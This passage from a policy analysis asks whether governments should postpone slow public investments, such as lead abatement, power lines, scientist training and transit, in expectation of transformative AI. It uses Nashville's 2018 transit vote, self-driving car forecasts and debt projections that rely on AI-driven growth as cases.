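The option value has halved, from 28 to 14. Waiting is now worthwhile only if it forfeits less than about 12% of the programme's benefits, compared with 26% before. If the government learned nothing in five years, waiting would never be better than starting now.

A government could also watch for signs that transformative AI is near. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions when AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or when it has taken over more than half of AI research. But they doubt that such signs can work as automatic tripwires. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

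Postponing a programme also risks never making a proper decision about it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, cites an earlier argument that a sequence of decisions is only a real option if the firm has a credible right to go ahead later, a limit on its losses, and a meaningful decision to make at that point. A ministry that postpones a programme without setting a date to decide, or without keeping the money available, has probably cancelled it.

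### Preparing without committing

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also considers a third choice, a small pilot. A firm that waits keeps its flexibility but learns nothing about using AI in its own organisation. A pilot lets it learn while postponing the large decision.

Public programmes often allow something similar, because their early stages take a long time but cost much less than the rest. Suppose the programme in the example needs five years of planning, which costs 10 of the 100, before the main spending begins. The government could pay for the planning now and decide on the other 90 in 2031. If it goes ahead, the benefits arrive as early as if it had committed the full 100 at the start.

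| Plan | Net value if five years settle the question | Net value if they show only whether AI has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to everything now | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, with no harm from delay | 48 | 34 |
| Wait, losing a fifth of the benefits | 26 | 11 |
| Plan now, decide on the rest later | 44 | 32 |

Planning first is far better than committing to everything, and better than waiting unless the delay does almost no harm. The advantage would shrink if planning took more of the budget, and would disappear for a programme that had to spend most of its money in the first year.

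### Four tests

The cost of delay decides most of these comparisons, and four questions help to estimate it.

1. Is there a critical period, in a life or in a natural system, after which the programme no longer works?
2. How many years of construction or training must pass before the benefits begin?
3. Does damage build up while the funder waits?
4. Could a larger budget later make up for the lost time?

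A long lead time matters little if more money could shorten it, so the most important question is often whether a delayed programme could catch up with extra funding. A board that chooses by minimax regret needs the answers too, because it still has to know what a delayed programme would yield in each scenario.

Funders can easily underestimate the harm from delay. The Center for Global Development's *Global Health's Timing Problem* argues that they usually measure delay from their financing decision, when they should measure it from the time a worthwhile intervention becomes available. Experts knew by the early 2000s that artemisinin-based drugs treated malaria better than chloroquine, but financing and procurement problems slowed the switch. Later studies found that delayed access to effective treatment substantially increased severe illness and transmission.

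Transformative AI complicates the question about catching up, because AI might do the catching up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the search for new drugs as an example. If AI will soon make the search much faster, looking for candidates by hand today will make a difference only until then. The same paper lists problems that people can't leave to a later AI, such as those where the opportunity to act will close before that AI arrives. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and people may not learn fast enough to make good decisions once change is under way.

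### Children exposed to lead

Lead does the most harm to a brain that is still developing. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues (2005) pooled data on 1,333 children and found that a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points. Doctors can remove some of the lead afterwards, but this doesn't seem to reverse the damage. In a trial with 780 young children, Walter Rogan and colleagues (2001) gave some a drug that lowered their blood lead, but three years later these children did no better on cognitive tests than those given a placebo.

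There is a critical period for preventing lead exposure, and with today's medicine, spending later can't make up for missing it. UNICEF and the charity Pure Earth estimated in 2020 that about a third of the world's children had at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. In a country with a million births a year and typical exposure, a five-year delay would affect roughly 1.7 million children above that level.

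The government would also gain almost nothing by waiting, because it commits little money in advance. It pays inspectors and laboratories year by year and can stop at any time. Results can also come quickly. Jenna Forsyth and colleagues (2023) found lead in 47% of turmeric samples from markets in Bangladesh in 2019. The government then cracked down on traders who used a lead pigment to brighten the spice, and by 2021 the researchers found none.

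Early nutrition seems to have a similar critical period. In a Guatemalan trial that started in 1969, researchers gave children in two villages a nutritious drink and children in two others a less nutritious one. John Hoddinott and colleagues (2008) found that men who had received the better drink throughout their first two years earned about 46% more per hour as adults. Receiving it after the age of three made no clear difference. The 46% estimate calls for caution because the trial covered only four villages and there was no similar effect on women's wages.

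If transformative AI arrives early, these programmes will probably be somewhat less valuable. Higher wages matter less if machines do most of the work, and an advanced AI might find a way to repair the damage from lead. But a child born in 2027 needs protection before anyone can know whether either will happen.

### A power line

The International Energy Agency reported in 2023 that new grid infrastructure often takes five to fifteen years to plan, permit and complete, compared with one to five years for a new wind or solar project. SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, took longer. Its developers began planning in 2006, and construction didn't start until 2023.

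A government that starts building a railway five years late will finish about five years late. More money would help less than one might expect, because much of the time goes on choosing a route, negotiating with landowners, holding public hearings and getting permits, none of which extra construction crews can speed up.

Power lines are therefore well suited to planning now and committing later. The government can choose the route and apply for permits in 2027, then decide in 2031 whether to pay for the steel and cable. Many transit projects could be handled the same way. The government can't put off the decision forever, because permits can expire and landowners along the route face uncertainty in the meantime.

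A power line may also be a better investment than most infrastructure if transformative AI arrives early, since data centres use a great deal of electricity. This depends on where it runs, since a line to a remote farming region would gain little from an AI boom.

### Carbon emissions

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that warming depends on the total amount people have emitted, and each year of delay in cutting emissions adds to that total. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate in 2021 was that every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C. The Global Carbon Project put world emissions at about 42 billion tonnes in 2025. If countries kept emitting at that rate for five years before starting the cuts they could start now, they would add 210 billion tonnes to the total, or about 0.09°C of warming.

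Later spending could undo this in principle. Machines can already remove carbon dioxide from the air, but at several hundred dollars a tonne or more. Even at $100 a tonne, removing 210 billion tonnes would cost $21 trillion. The chance that AI will make removal cheap is some reason to worry less about delay. Someone who puts that chance at 50% should roughly halve the harm they expect from the extra emissions.

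Economists haven't agreed on whether irreversibility favours faster or slower emissions cuts. Several models in the studies Pindyck reviewed favoured a slower start. In these models, money sunk in long-lived equipment mattered more because warming builds up slowly enough for countries to cut a little more later. In Pindyck's own models, a climate policy commits society to a future path of cuts at a large sunk cost, while a short delay adds only the emissions from that period. Models that included a possible catastrophe favoured faster cuts, but only if the risk rose strongly with the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. Solar and wind power have become far cheaper since Pindyck wrote in 2006, which weakens the sunk-cost argument for waiting.

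In a model by Clarke and Reed, a catastrophe can strike at any time and end all welfare. If pollution doesn't affect the likelihood of the catastrophe, people should accept more pollution now, because they may not be around to suffer from it. Someone who expects AI to make today's climate policy irrelevant, whether by solving the problem or by ending civilisation, is making the same argument. It justifies somewhat smaller emissions cuts, but not waiting to see what AI does, since emissions keep accumulating in the meantime.

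Pindyck gives another reason to spread emissions cuts over time. If the cost rises faster than the size of the cut, a modest cut today can save a country from having to make one twice as large later, at more than twice the cost.

### Training a scientist

An American doctorate takes about seven years, so a student who starts graduate school in 2027 will finish around 2034. Many then spend years in junior posts before they lead their own research. The US National Institutes of Health reports that scientists are, on average, in their forties when they win their first major grant from the agency.

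A country that stopped training scientists would find it hard to catch up. Suppose it normally admits 1,000 doctoral students a year and cancels five intakes, from 2027 to 2031. If it then raises its intake by half, it will need ten years to admit the missing 5,000, and the last of them will finish in 2048. The larger classes will also need more supervisors when fewer young scientists are available to supervise. Money alone can't solve this quickly. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that a large share of any increase in American government research spending went to higher pay for existing scientists, because the number of scientists is slow to rise.

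Sarma and colleagues conclude that governments should support research and talent steadily whatever they believe about arrival dates, because stopping and starting is expensive. This is good advice for a government that gives late arrival a substantial chance, but they apply it too widely. A long lead time makes delay harmful if AI arrives late, but it also makes the investment more likely to come too late if AI arrives early. Ord's curve gives a probability of about 40% that transformative AI will arrive before 2035, roughly when the 2027 students will be starting their first jobs. AI that can do research would compete with scientists more directly than with almost anyone else.

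One commenter on *Should global health donors focus on R&D?* would normally have said yes, but gave a 50% chance of AGI within about four years and so recommended bed nets and cash transfers. That advice is reasonable for a donor with that forecast. But a government that applied the same reasoning and cancelled five student intakes would save little and might spend two decades repairing the damage. It should at least keep enough supervisors and students to expand again later.

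### What can wait

A university's new office building passes all four tests. Nobody has to use it at a certain age, it takes perhaps three years to build, and the same money will buy much the same building in 2031. As long as the old offices are safe, the university loses only five years of somewhat better working conditions by waiting. It might even gain, because AI could change how many administrators it needs. Repairing a leaking archive would be different, because water would keep damaging the records during the delay.

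An endowment can wait as well. Suppose a donor plans to give a museum $10 million, from which it will spend 4% a year. Postponing the gift for five years costs the museum about $2 million in spending. If the donor's investments earn 4% a year over that time, they grow by about $2.2 million, which the donor can add to the gift. The museum ends up with roughly what it would have had, and the donor can use the money differently if transformative AI arrives before the gift is made.

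### What a believer in early arrival should still fund

Someone who thinks early arrival is 60% likely shouldn't commit to the whole programme in the worked example, because they would lose 10 on average. But suppose the next five years would show only whether AI had arrived, and half the chance of early arrival fell within that period. Planning now and deciding later would then still gain 8, and would be better than waiting if the delay reduced the benefits by more than about 4%. Planning stops being worthwhile only when the chance of early arrival exceeds two-thirds. Someone at 60% should therefore still pay for the routes, permits and designs of good slow projects, even if they would refuse to pay for construction.

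Funders should also support programmes that help people within a few years and that a government can stop at any time, such as removing lead from spices, feeding infants and vaccinating children. They have good reason to support emissions cuts that are already cheap or that also clean the air people breathe now. They can more easily leave aside expensive equipment that would take decades to justify its cost.

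Some slow investments become more valuable if AI arrives early. Clinics that can run drug trials are one example, and in a 2026 call for proposals Deena Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, adds drug regulators. Systems that support people who lose their jobs are another example. Sarma and colleagues think a government can wait for signs of unemployment before paying out more money, but setting up better unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits takes years of legislation and administration. A government that expects AI to displace workers in 2030 should already have started setting them up.

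## Self-driving car forecasts as a reason not to build public transit

American cities faced a similar choice in the 2010s. They asked voters to pay for railways and bus lanes that would take years to build, while carmakers and technology companies promised that cars would soon drive themselves. Opponents of the plans said it was better to wait for the cars. Self-driving software is narrow AI, far short of transformative, but enough time has passed to check the forecasts and see what became of the plans.

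### What the companies promised

Between 2012 and 2018, Google, Waymo, several carmakers, the ride-hailing company Lyft and the think tank RethinkX all named dates for the arrival of self-driving cars. Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving project and now leads the American market for driverless taxis.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people could use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
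| August 2013 | Nissan | Self-driving cars on sale by 2020 | Nissan sold only driver assistance |
| July 2016 | BMW | A fully autonomous car in production by 2021 | Its 2021 flagship still needed a driver |
| August 2016 | Ford | Driverless cars in a ride-hailing service, in high volume, in 2021 | Ford gave up on the project in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
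| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive took place by then |
| May 2017 | RethinkX | Driverless fleets would provide 95% of American passenger miles by 2030 | Far off track in 2026 |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Its service opened in San Francisco in 2022, and the company stopped funding it in 2024 |
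| March 2018 | Waymo | Enough cars for a million trips a day by 2020 | About 500,000 trips a *week* in spring 2026 |

Brin's forecast came closest, since the public waited only about three years longer than he suggested. Waymo's may be the most instructive, because the company eventually built the service. By spring 2026 it was providing about 71,000 trips a day, a fourteenth of what it had planned for 2020.

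The table isn't a fair sample, because most of these forecasters were raising money or selling cars, and people remember broken promises better than cautious guesses. Cities could also have found more cautious forecasts at the time. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said in March 2016 that the cars might take three years in some places and thirty in others, which has held up well. Vanderbilt University's *Nashville Transit Plan* (2018), published the day before Nashville voted on its transit plan, reported Vanderbilt engineer Dan Work's view that autonomous vehicles could help traffic, but not anytime soon.

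### The case for waiting

Randal O'Toole, then a senior fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, had argued since at least 2009 that driverless cars would soon take over, according to SaportaReport. In *It's the Last Stop on the Light-Rail Gravy Train*, O'Toole (2017) applied the argument to Nashville's planned light-rail network. The first line wouldn't open until 2026, and he asked who would want to use it by then. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that he also predicted transit could disappear by 2030 outside New York and a few other urban centres.

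O'Toole's case against transit was stronger than his forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive. The average urban resident took about 50 transit trips in 1970 and only 39 by 2017, despite more than $1 trillion in subsidies, according to figures from his Cato paper quoted in Conversable Economist's *What's next for mass transit* (2017). Los Angeles had cut bus services to pay for new rail lines and lost nearly four bus riders for every rail rider it gained. Transit agencies across the country had a repair backlog of almost $100 billion.

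Rail planners also had a poor forecasting record. Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found in 2002 that rail projects around the world cost on average about 45% more than planned. In 2005 they found that new lines attracted only about half the predicted passengers.

The economist John Cochrane added that trains last around fifty years, so a city that buys them commits itself to old technology (Cochrane, 2017, *two on energy subsidies*). Investors made a similar point in *Pave Over the Subway?* (Badger, 2018), a *New York Times* report on how driverless cars had entered city politics. One of them, Frank Chen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, begged cities not to build light rail until they had seen how the economics of self-driving cars worked out. This option-value argument is a reasonable one against tunnels and tracks, which a city can't move or resell.

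The argument is much weaker against bus lanes. If driverless vehicles turn out to be better, a city can repaint the lane or let them use it. O'Toole's own column recommended buses over rail. But campaigners elsewhere used the same forecasts against buses, as Jarrett Walker, a transit consultant, showed in *How “Innovation” Chatter Limits Urban Mobility Today* (Human Transit, 2016). In Indianapolis, opponents said that new technology would make permanent bus lanes obsolete, and called the plan "a quaint 1940's solution". In Detroit, opponents warned against locking the region into "a dinosaur mass transit system" for decades.

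### Cars without drivers still take up space

Walker replied that a car takes up about the same amount of street with or without a driver, so a dense city still has to move many people in large vehicles. He also expected driverless cars to create traffic, because people travel more when travel gets easier.

According to Badger, a motorway lane carries about 2,000 cars an hour, and autonomous cars might quadruple that by driving closer together. With an average of 1.5 people in each car, the lane would carry 12,000 people an hour. *Derailed* (Accuardi, 2019), a study of the Nashville vote, puts the capacity of light rail or buses in their own lanes at up to 25,000 people an hour. The best rail systems carry more than 50,000.

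Robotaxis also drive without passengers, and in California these empty miles are now nearly half of Waymo's total (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Each mile of passenger travel therefore puts almost two miles of traffic on the road, which supports Walker's prediction.

But capacity is valuable only if people use it. Accuardi estimates that an ordinary city lane carries about 1,600 people an hour in cars, so a rail lane that attracts 1,500 riders an hour makes no better use of the street. Nashville's transit area has only about 1,300 residents per square mile, and about 2% of its commuters use transit. Walker concedes that the answer may differ in low-density suburbs. His reply is very strong for Manhattan and the busiest corridors of a city like Nashville, but fairly weak for the rest of such a city.

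### Nashville votes no

Nashville's plan included 28 miles of light rail, 27 miles of bus rapid transit (buses with their own lanes and few stops) and a tunnel under the city centre. Supporters said it would cost $5.4 billion in 2017 prices. With inflation, operating costs and interest, the total was $8.9 billion, and the council put that figure on the ballot.

Critics offered driverless cars as an alternative. *Critics See Transit as Old Fashioned* (Brasuell, 2018) quotes *The Tennessean* as calling reliance on old technology "a common complaint from opponents". Just before early voting began, Nashville council member Robert Swope proposed a rival system of self-driving electric buses and double-decked motorways. He said the city could finish it in under five years for $1.65 billion (WPLN, *Nashville councilman wants self driving buses and stacked interstates*). No city had a network of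 self-driving buses on that scale, so he had little evidence for his estimate.

On 1 May 2018, voters rejected the transit plan by 79,327 votes to 44,636, according to the Eno Center for Transportation (2018). Opponents had used similar arguments about new technology in three other regions in November 2016, with very different results.

| Vote | Plan | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle area, 2016 | $54 billion, mostly for light rail | 54% |
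| Indianapolis, 2016 | Roughly $55 million a year for buses | 59% |
| Detroit region, 2016 | $4.6 billion over twenty years | 49.5% |
| Nashville, 2018 | $5.4 billion for light rail and buses | 36% |
| Nashville, 2024 | $3.1 billion for buses, pavements and traffic signals | 66% |

### Did the forecasts change any votes?

In Nashville, other explanations fit the evidence better. Mayor Megan Barry was the public face of the plan until a scandal over an affair with her bodyguard forced her to resign in March 2018. More than half of voters had supported the plan as late as January, and the campaign's polls showed the biggest drop in support after she left. Forecasts of driverless cars had been in the news for years by then, so they can't easily explain why support collapsed within a few weeks.

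The main opposition group called itself NoTax4Tracks, and its first television advertisement was about taxes. It also told African American voters that wealthier people would get the trains while they got "the bus and the bill". When the chamber of commerce polled voters afterwards, those the campaign hadn't expected to turn out were overwhelmingly worried about the cost and whether the city could carry out the plan.

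Accuardi blames the plan's supporters for haste, for consulting too few people, and for neglecting the African American voters they were counting on. He also warns about "techno optimism", and lists the idea that light rail was outdated among several criticisms of the plan. His employer, TransitCenter, promotes public transit and had helped the city prepare its transport agenda, so it had little reason to play down a bad argument against trains. The Eno Center's account doesn't mention driverless cars at all. Mark McDonald (2018), an engineering professor in Nashville, thought the planners should have paid the technology more attention, but he put the cost of the rail and the tunnel ahead of it.

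To reverse the result, 17,346 people would have had to switch from "no" to "yes". The forecasts were decisive only if they persuaded more than one in five of the people who voted "no", which seems unlikely. In Detroit, the margin was about 18,000 votes out of 1.8 million, so a change of mind by one "no" voter in a hundred would have been enough. Even an argument that persuaded few people could have decided that vote, but so could almost anything else, and we can't tell from the evidence which did.

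O'Toole told Badger that he had considered transit a waste of money long before people got excited about driverless cars, so the forecasts supported an objection he already held. They may have mattered more to undecided voters, because opponents could now promise something better instead of only opposing transit. NoTax4Tracks asked why Nashville couldn't wait for another plan, and waiting sounds more sensible if a new technology is coming.

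Officials may have been easier to influence than voters, but their decisions can also have other motives. Las Vegas was preparing its first light-rail line when Badger wrote, and the head of its transport commission doubted that the more ambitious visions of driverless travel would be realized within five years. In 2019 the commission chose rapid buses for the route instead, at about half the estimated cost of rail. That saving alone could explain the decision.

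### Robotaxis reach Nashville

O'Toole was nearly right on one point, as Waymo began carrying the public in Nashville in spring 2026, the year the first light-rail line was due to open. Its initial service area was 60 square miles, including the main entertainment district (Pointer and Hauser, *Waymo officially launches its first self-driving car rides across Nashville*). In September, Nashville became the first city where people could order a Waymo through Lyft's app (Tamburin and Muller, 2026, *Lyft expands its Waymo robotaxi partnership in Nashville*). Zimmer had forecast that most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars by 2021.

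Waymo's robotaxi service is already running, but it is small. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of just over 100 cars in Nashville, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 1,200 in San Francisco. Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September, or around 24 per car. If the Nashville cars are equally busy, they provide about 2,400 rides a day in a city of roughly 700,000 people.

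Driverless rides also cost more than transit, although O'Toole expected them to cost less. A bus ride in Nashville costs $2. In spring 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that the average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20, several dollars more than an Uber.

Growth has been fast, though. Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Within a week in October, it added almost 250 square miles across five areas, including Nashville (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Badger had warned that cities were relying on investors to stay patient, and so far investors have. In February, the Business Times' *Waymo goes fully autonomous in Nashville* reported that the company had just raised $16 billion.

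Waymo also has rivals. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat, and Amazon's Zoox opened a small one in Las Vegas that September. In China, Baidu said it was providing 250,000 driverless rides a week by autumn 2025.

Public transit lost many passengers because of the pandemic, not robotaxis. American ridership fell by about half in 2020, and many office workers never returned to commuting five days a week. By early 2025, ridership had recovered to about 85% of its pre-pandemic level, according to the American Public Transportation Association. Americans now take roughly 300 transit trips for every Waymo ride. The opponents were right that demand would be lower than planners assumed, but neither side foresaw the reason.

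In November 2024, Nashville voted on a new transit plan that had no light rail and needed half the eventual tax increase of the old one. It promised buses at all hours, safer streets and nearly 600 better traffic signals, according to Metro Nashville. Nearly two-thirds of voters approved it, when Waymo was already carrying passengers in three other cities. This is some evidence that driverless cars weren't what had worried people in 2018. It isn't conclusive, because the new plan was cheaper and the vote was held on the day of a presidential election, when far more people turned out.

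### What the delay cost

During the 2018 campaign, supporters warned that bringing another plan to voters would take five to ten years, and it took six and a half. How much the delay cost Nashville depends on which prices one uses.

Between 2018 and 2024, consumer prices and the construction cost index published by the trade magazine *Engineering News-Record* both rose by about a quarter. By that measure, building became no more expensive relative to everything else. But the federal government's index of highway construction costs rose by more than half. If the true increase for transit was 60%, a plan that cost $5.4 billion in 2017 prices would have cost $8.6 billion by 2024. Adjusted for general inflation, that is an increase of about $1.5 billion in 2017 dollars.

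That is an upper estimate, because Nashville would have spread construction over fifteen years and paid the higher prices for much of it anyway. If half the work would have come after the price increase, the extra cost falls to about $750 million. The city has also dropped the light rail, so it may never pay the extra cost.

Bus riders had a more definite loss, going more than six years without improvements that were supposed to come quickly. Passengers lost no light-rail service in that time, because the first line wasn't due until 2026. Residents also avoided several years of the taxes that would have paid for the plan.

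The forecasts caused these losses only if they changed the result. If only one Nashville voter in fifty opposed the plan because of them, it would have failed anyway.

### Two forecasts in one

A light-rail line that opened in 2026 might last until 2076. It would get four years of use if robotaxis emptied it in 2030 and fourteen if they emptied it in 2040. The extra ten years are only a fifth of that lifespan, so the failure of the early forecasts doesn't show that Nashville should have built its line. That would require robotaxis to take decades longer to replace trains, or never to replace them on busy routes.

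O'Toole's argument depended on forecasts of when cars would drive themselves and whether people would then stop needing trains and buses. The first forecast was too optimistic by several years. The second mattered more to the value of the railway, and we don't yet know whether it was right. A programme's benefits can likewise continue after transformative AI arrives.

Self-driving cars are only one case, and waiting for a new technology is not always a mistake. Many African countries never built extensive landline networks, and mobile phones later made most of the missing lines unnecessary. Driverless cars may also be a poor guide to how fast other kinds of AI will spread, because Waymo has to buy vehicles and prepare for each new city, while online software can reach every city at once.

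Cities also had options between building a railway and building nothing. The cheapest of three transit plans that Nashville's planners considered in 2016 had seven rapid bus lines and no new rail. Its capital cost was $800 million, less than the estimated cost of the downtown tunnel.

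## Budgets, pensions and population policy that count on AI growth

Nashville's opponents of light rail used a forecast about technology to argue against spending money. A government can also use a forecast that AI will soon make the country rich enough to cope as a reason to keep borrowing, or to leave pensions and a shrinking workforce alone. If the growth comes late, the debt will be larger and the country will still be short of workers.

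### Who is counting on AI growth

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has made the boldest claims. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that AI and robotics were "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis" (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 he told listeners of another podcast not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because it wouldn't matter. HousingWire also quotes his condition, "If any of the things that we said are true". By February he was predicting that the country would go bankrupt without AI and robotics (Fortune, 2026).

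Musk sells AI and robots, and his forecasts don't commit any government to act. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, is in a better position to act on his own forecasts. When the national debt passed $40 trillion in August 2026, he said "we can grow our way out of that", according to Lichtenberg (2026). In September he said 3% growth would be enough if the government also restrained its spending (Financial News, *Bessent*, 2026). Neither remark mentions AI, though Fortune (2026) attributes confidence in American growth mainly to the AI boom.

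The president's budget for fiscal year 2027 relies on such a forecast. It assumes that the economy will grow by about 3% a year after inflation for a decade. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that makes forecasts for Congress, expects 1.8% from 2027. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *An Overview of the President's FY 2027 Budget*, federal debt would fall to 94% of GDP by 2036 on the budget's assumptions. The budget's policies contribute almost nothing to this decline, since debt falls to 95% in the budget's own baseline, which excludes them. American Action Forum's *CBO’s Estimate of the President’s FY 2027 Budget* calculates that debt under the same budget would reach 121% with CBO's economic projections.

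It is less clear whether the White House is counting on AI in particular. Axios' *Trump's all guns, no butter budget proposal* (2026) points out that the forecast implies much faster productivity growth than in recent decades, "perhaps from AI advances". The link to AI is the journalist's inference, but AI is the obvious candidate for the source of the extra growth.

CBO also now projects 2.4 million fewer working-age Americans in 2035 than it did a year earlier, partly because of tighter immigration rules. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people*, describes the administration as betting that AI will make up for the missing workers. The administration would presumably have restricted immigration anyway, but with fewer workers, it needs faster productivity growth to reach the same economic growth.

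British ministers have less freedom to choose a convenient forecast because the independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the forecasts for their budgets. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* reports that in November 2025 the OBR cut its projection for trend productivity growth to 1% or less in every year to 2030. The OBR thought AI might eventually raise that growth by as much as 0.8 percentage points a year. That would transform the public finances, but Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that most of the gain would probably come too late for the current government.

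### How much growth AI might add

The highest of the well-known estimates is more than twenty times the lowest. The lowest comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who published *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* in 2024. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks, and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. If AI cuts the cost of these by 14.4% on average, total productivity rises by

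*0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66%*

Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. But the result depends on its inputs. If companies used AI for half of the tasks it could affect and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be 2.9%. In a 2024 reply, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same method to other published estimates of the inputs, and their median result was about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

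Official and academic forecasters mostly fall between these positions. They include CBO, the OBR, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania) and economists at the OECD. The Spokesman-Review cites two older private estimates, from Goldman Sachs and McKinsey.

| Estimate | Period | Effect of AI on productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Ten years | At most 0.66% in total, or under 0.07 points a year |
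| CBO, 2026 | 2026–2036 | 0.1 points a year |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | To 2035 and 2055 | 1.5% in total by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 |
| McKinsey, 2023 | To 2040 | 0.1–0.6 points a year |
| OECD economists, 2024 | Ten years | 0.25–0.6 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | Ten years | 0.07–1.24 points a year, median 0.68 |
| OBR, 2025 | Within ten years | Up to 0.8 points a year, mostly in the second half |
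| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Ten years from wide adoption | 1.5 points a year |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some measure output per worker and others exclude the effect of extra equipment. They also differ on whether the boost lasts. In the Penn Wharton forecast, it peaks at about 0.2 percentage points a year in the early 2030s and then nearly disappears, once companies have automated what they can. A one-off 3% gain in GDP would reduce debt from 140% of GDP to 136%, which helps only a little.

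Acemoglu's figure and CBO's now look low. *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix* (Pringle, 2026) cites a June study from the Centre for Economic Policy Research that attributes 1.8% growth in labour productivity to AI in 2026, whereas CBO expects AI to raise output by 1% over a decade. The study derived its figure from revenues and employment, and the gains may not all appear in national statistics, but even a third of that growth would be several times the annual rate CBO assumes.

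None of these forecasts describes transformative AI. Even if such AI only doubled the rate of technological progress, it would add about 1.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, more than any official estimate in the table.

### What faster growth does to debt

Economists usually measure a government's debt as a share of GDP. The share changes each year according to

*next year's debt = this year's debt × (1 + i) / (1 + g) + p*

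Here *i* is the interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of GDP, and *p* is the primary deficit, the amount by which spending other than interest exceeds revenue. Interest increases the debt, while growth reduces it relative to GDP.

Suppose debt is 100% of GDP, interest and growth are both 4% (including inflation), and the primary deficit is 2% of GDP. The US is close to this. CBO (2026) puts debt at 101% of GDP and the primary deficit at 2.6%, falling to 2.1% by 2036. Because interest and growth cancel out, the ratio of debt to GDP rises by two percentage points a year and reaches 140% after twenty years.

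If AI raises growth to 5% and nothing else changes, debt is about 119% of GDP after twenty years. But a government that expects the growth may spend some of it in advance. The table shows what happens if it spends an extra 1% of GDP every year.

| Primary deficit | Growth 4%, interest 4% | Growth 5%, interest 4% | Growth 5%, interest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of GDP | 140% | 119% | 140% |
| 3% of GDP | 160% | 137% | 160% |

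The extra spending uses up nearly all the benefit of the growth, and if the growth never comes, debt reaches 160% of GDP. A full extra point of growth is also a generous assumption. With CBO's 0.1 points, debt would still reach 138% of GDP without any extra spending.

A more cautious government could hold the primary deficit at 2% for ten years and spend the extra 1% only if the growth had appeared by then. Debt would be about 129% with the growth and the extra spending, and 140% with neither.

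#### If interest rates rise too

In the right-hand column, interest rates rise as much as growth does, and the whole gain disappears. There is good reason to expect rates to rise at least somewhat. Companies borrow more when investment is more profitable, and households save less when they expect to be richer, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that CBO assumes interest rates would rise by roughly as much as productivity growth.

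The government would pay the higher rate only on debt it refinanced or newly issued. If it refinanced a sixth of its debt each year, the debt would be about 135% of GDP after twenty years instead of 140%. Dynan and her colleagues add that an AI boom might hold rates down by attracting foreign savings, or push them up by keeping demand for data centres and power stations high.

The White House, unlike CBO, expects faster growth to come with lower interest rates. Its budget has the ten-year rate falling to 3.3% from 2030, as Tax Policy Center's *The White House Budget’s Clearest Message May Be What It Leaves Out* notes. With 5% growth and 3.3% interest on all debt, the debt in the example would reach only 107% of GDP. Kevin Warsh, whom Trump chose in January 2026 to lead the Federal Reserve, has argued that AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates. But lower inflation also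 slows the growth of GDP in dollars, so it does little to change the gap between growth and interest rates, which is what matters here.

#### Savings that depend on spending less

The example holds the primary deficit constant as a share of GDP. Official projections let it vary, which explains most of the reduction in debt they show from faster growth. In 2025 CBO calculated that an extra half percentage point of productivity growth a year would leave debt at 113% of GDP in 2055 instead of 156%. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) quotes the investment firm Apollo's conclusion that "AI could solve the US fiscal problem".

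Dynan and her colleagues repeated the exercise with CBO's newer figures. The half point now reduces debt in 2056 from 175% of GDP to 136%. Of that 39-point reduction, only 2 points come from higher revenue as a share of GDP, and 7 come from the effects of growth and interest on existing debt. The other 30 come from programmes whose spending grows more slowly than the economy. Defence, roads, research and education would all shrink relative to the rest of the economy, and retired people would fall behind workers.

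American governments haven't held spending down as the economy grew. Domestic spending outside the largest benefit programmes has shown no trend as a share of GDP for six decades. The three economists therefore call the projected gain "at least partly illusory". Even if Congress held spending down, debt would keep rising in every scenario they examined, including one that added a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

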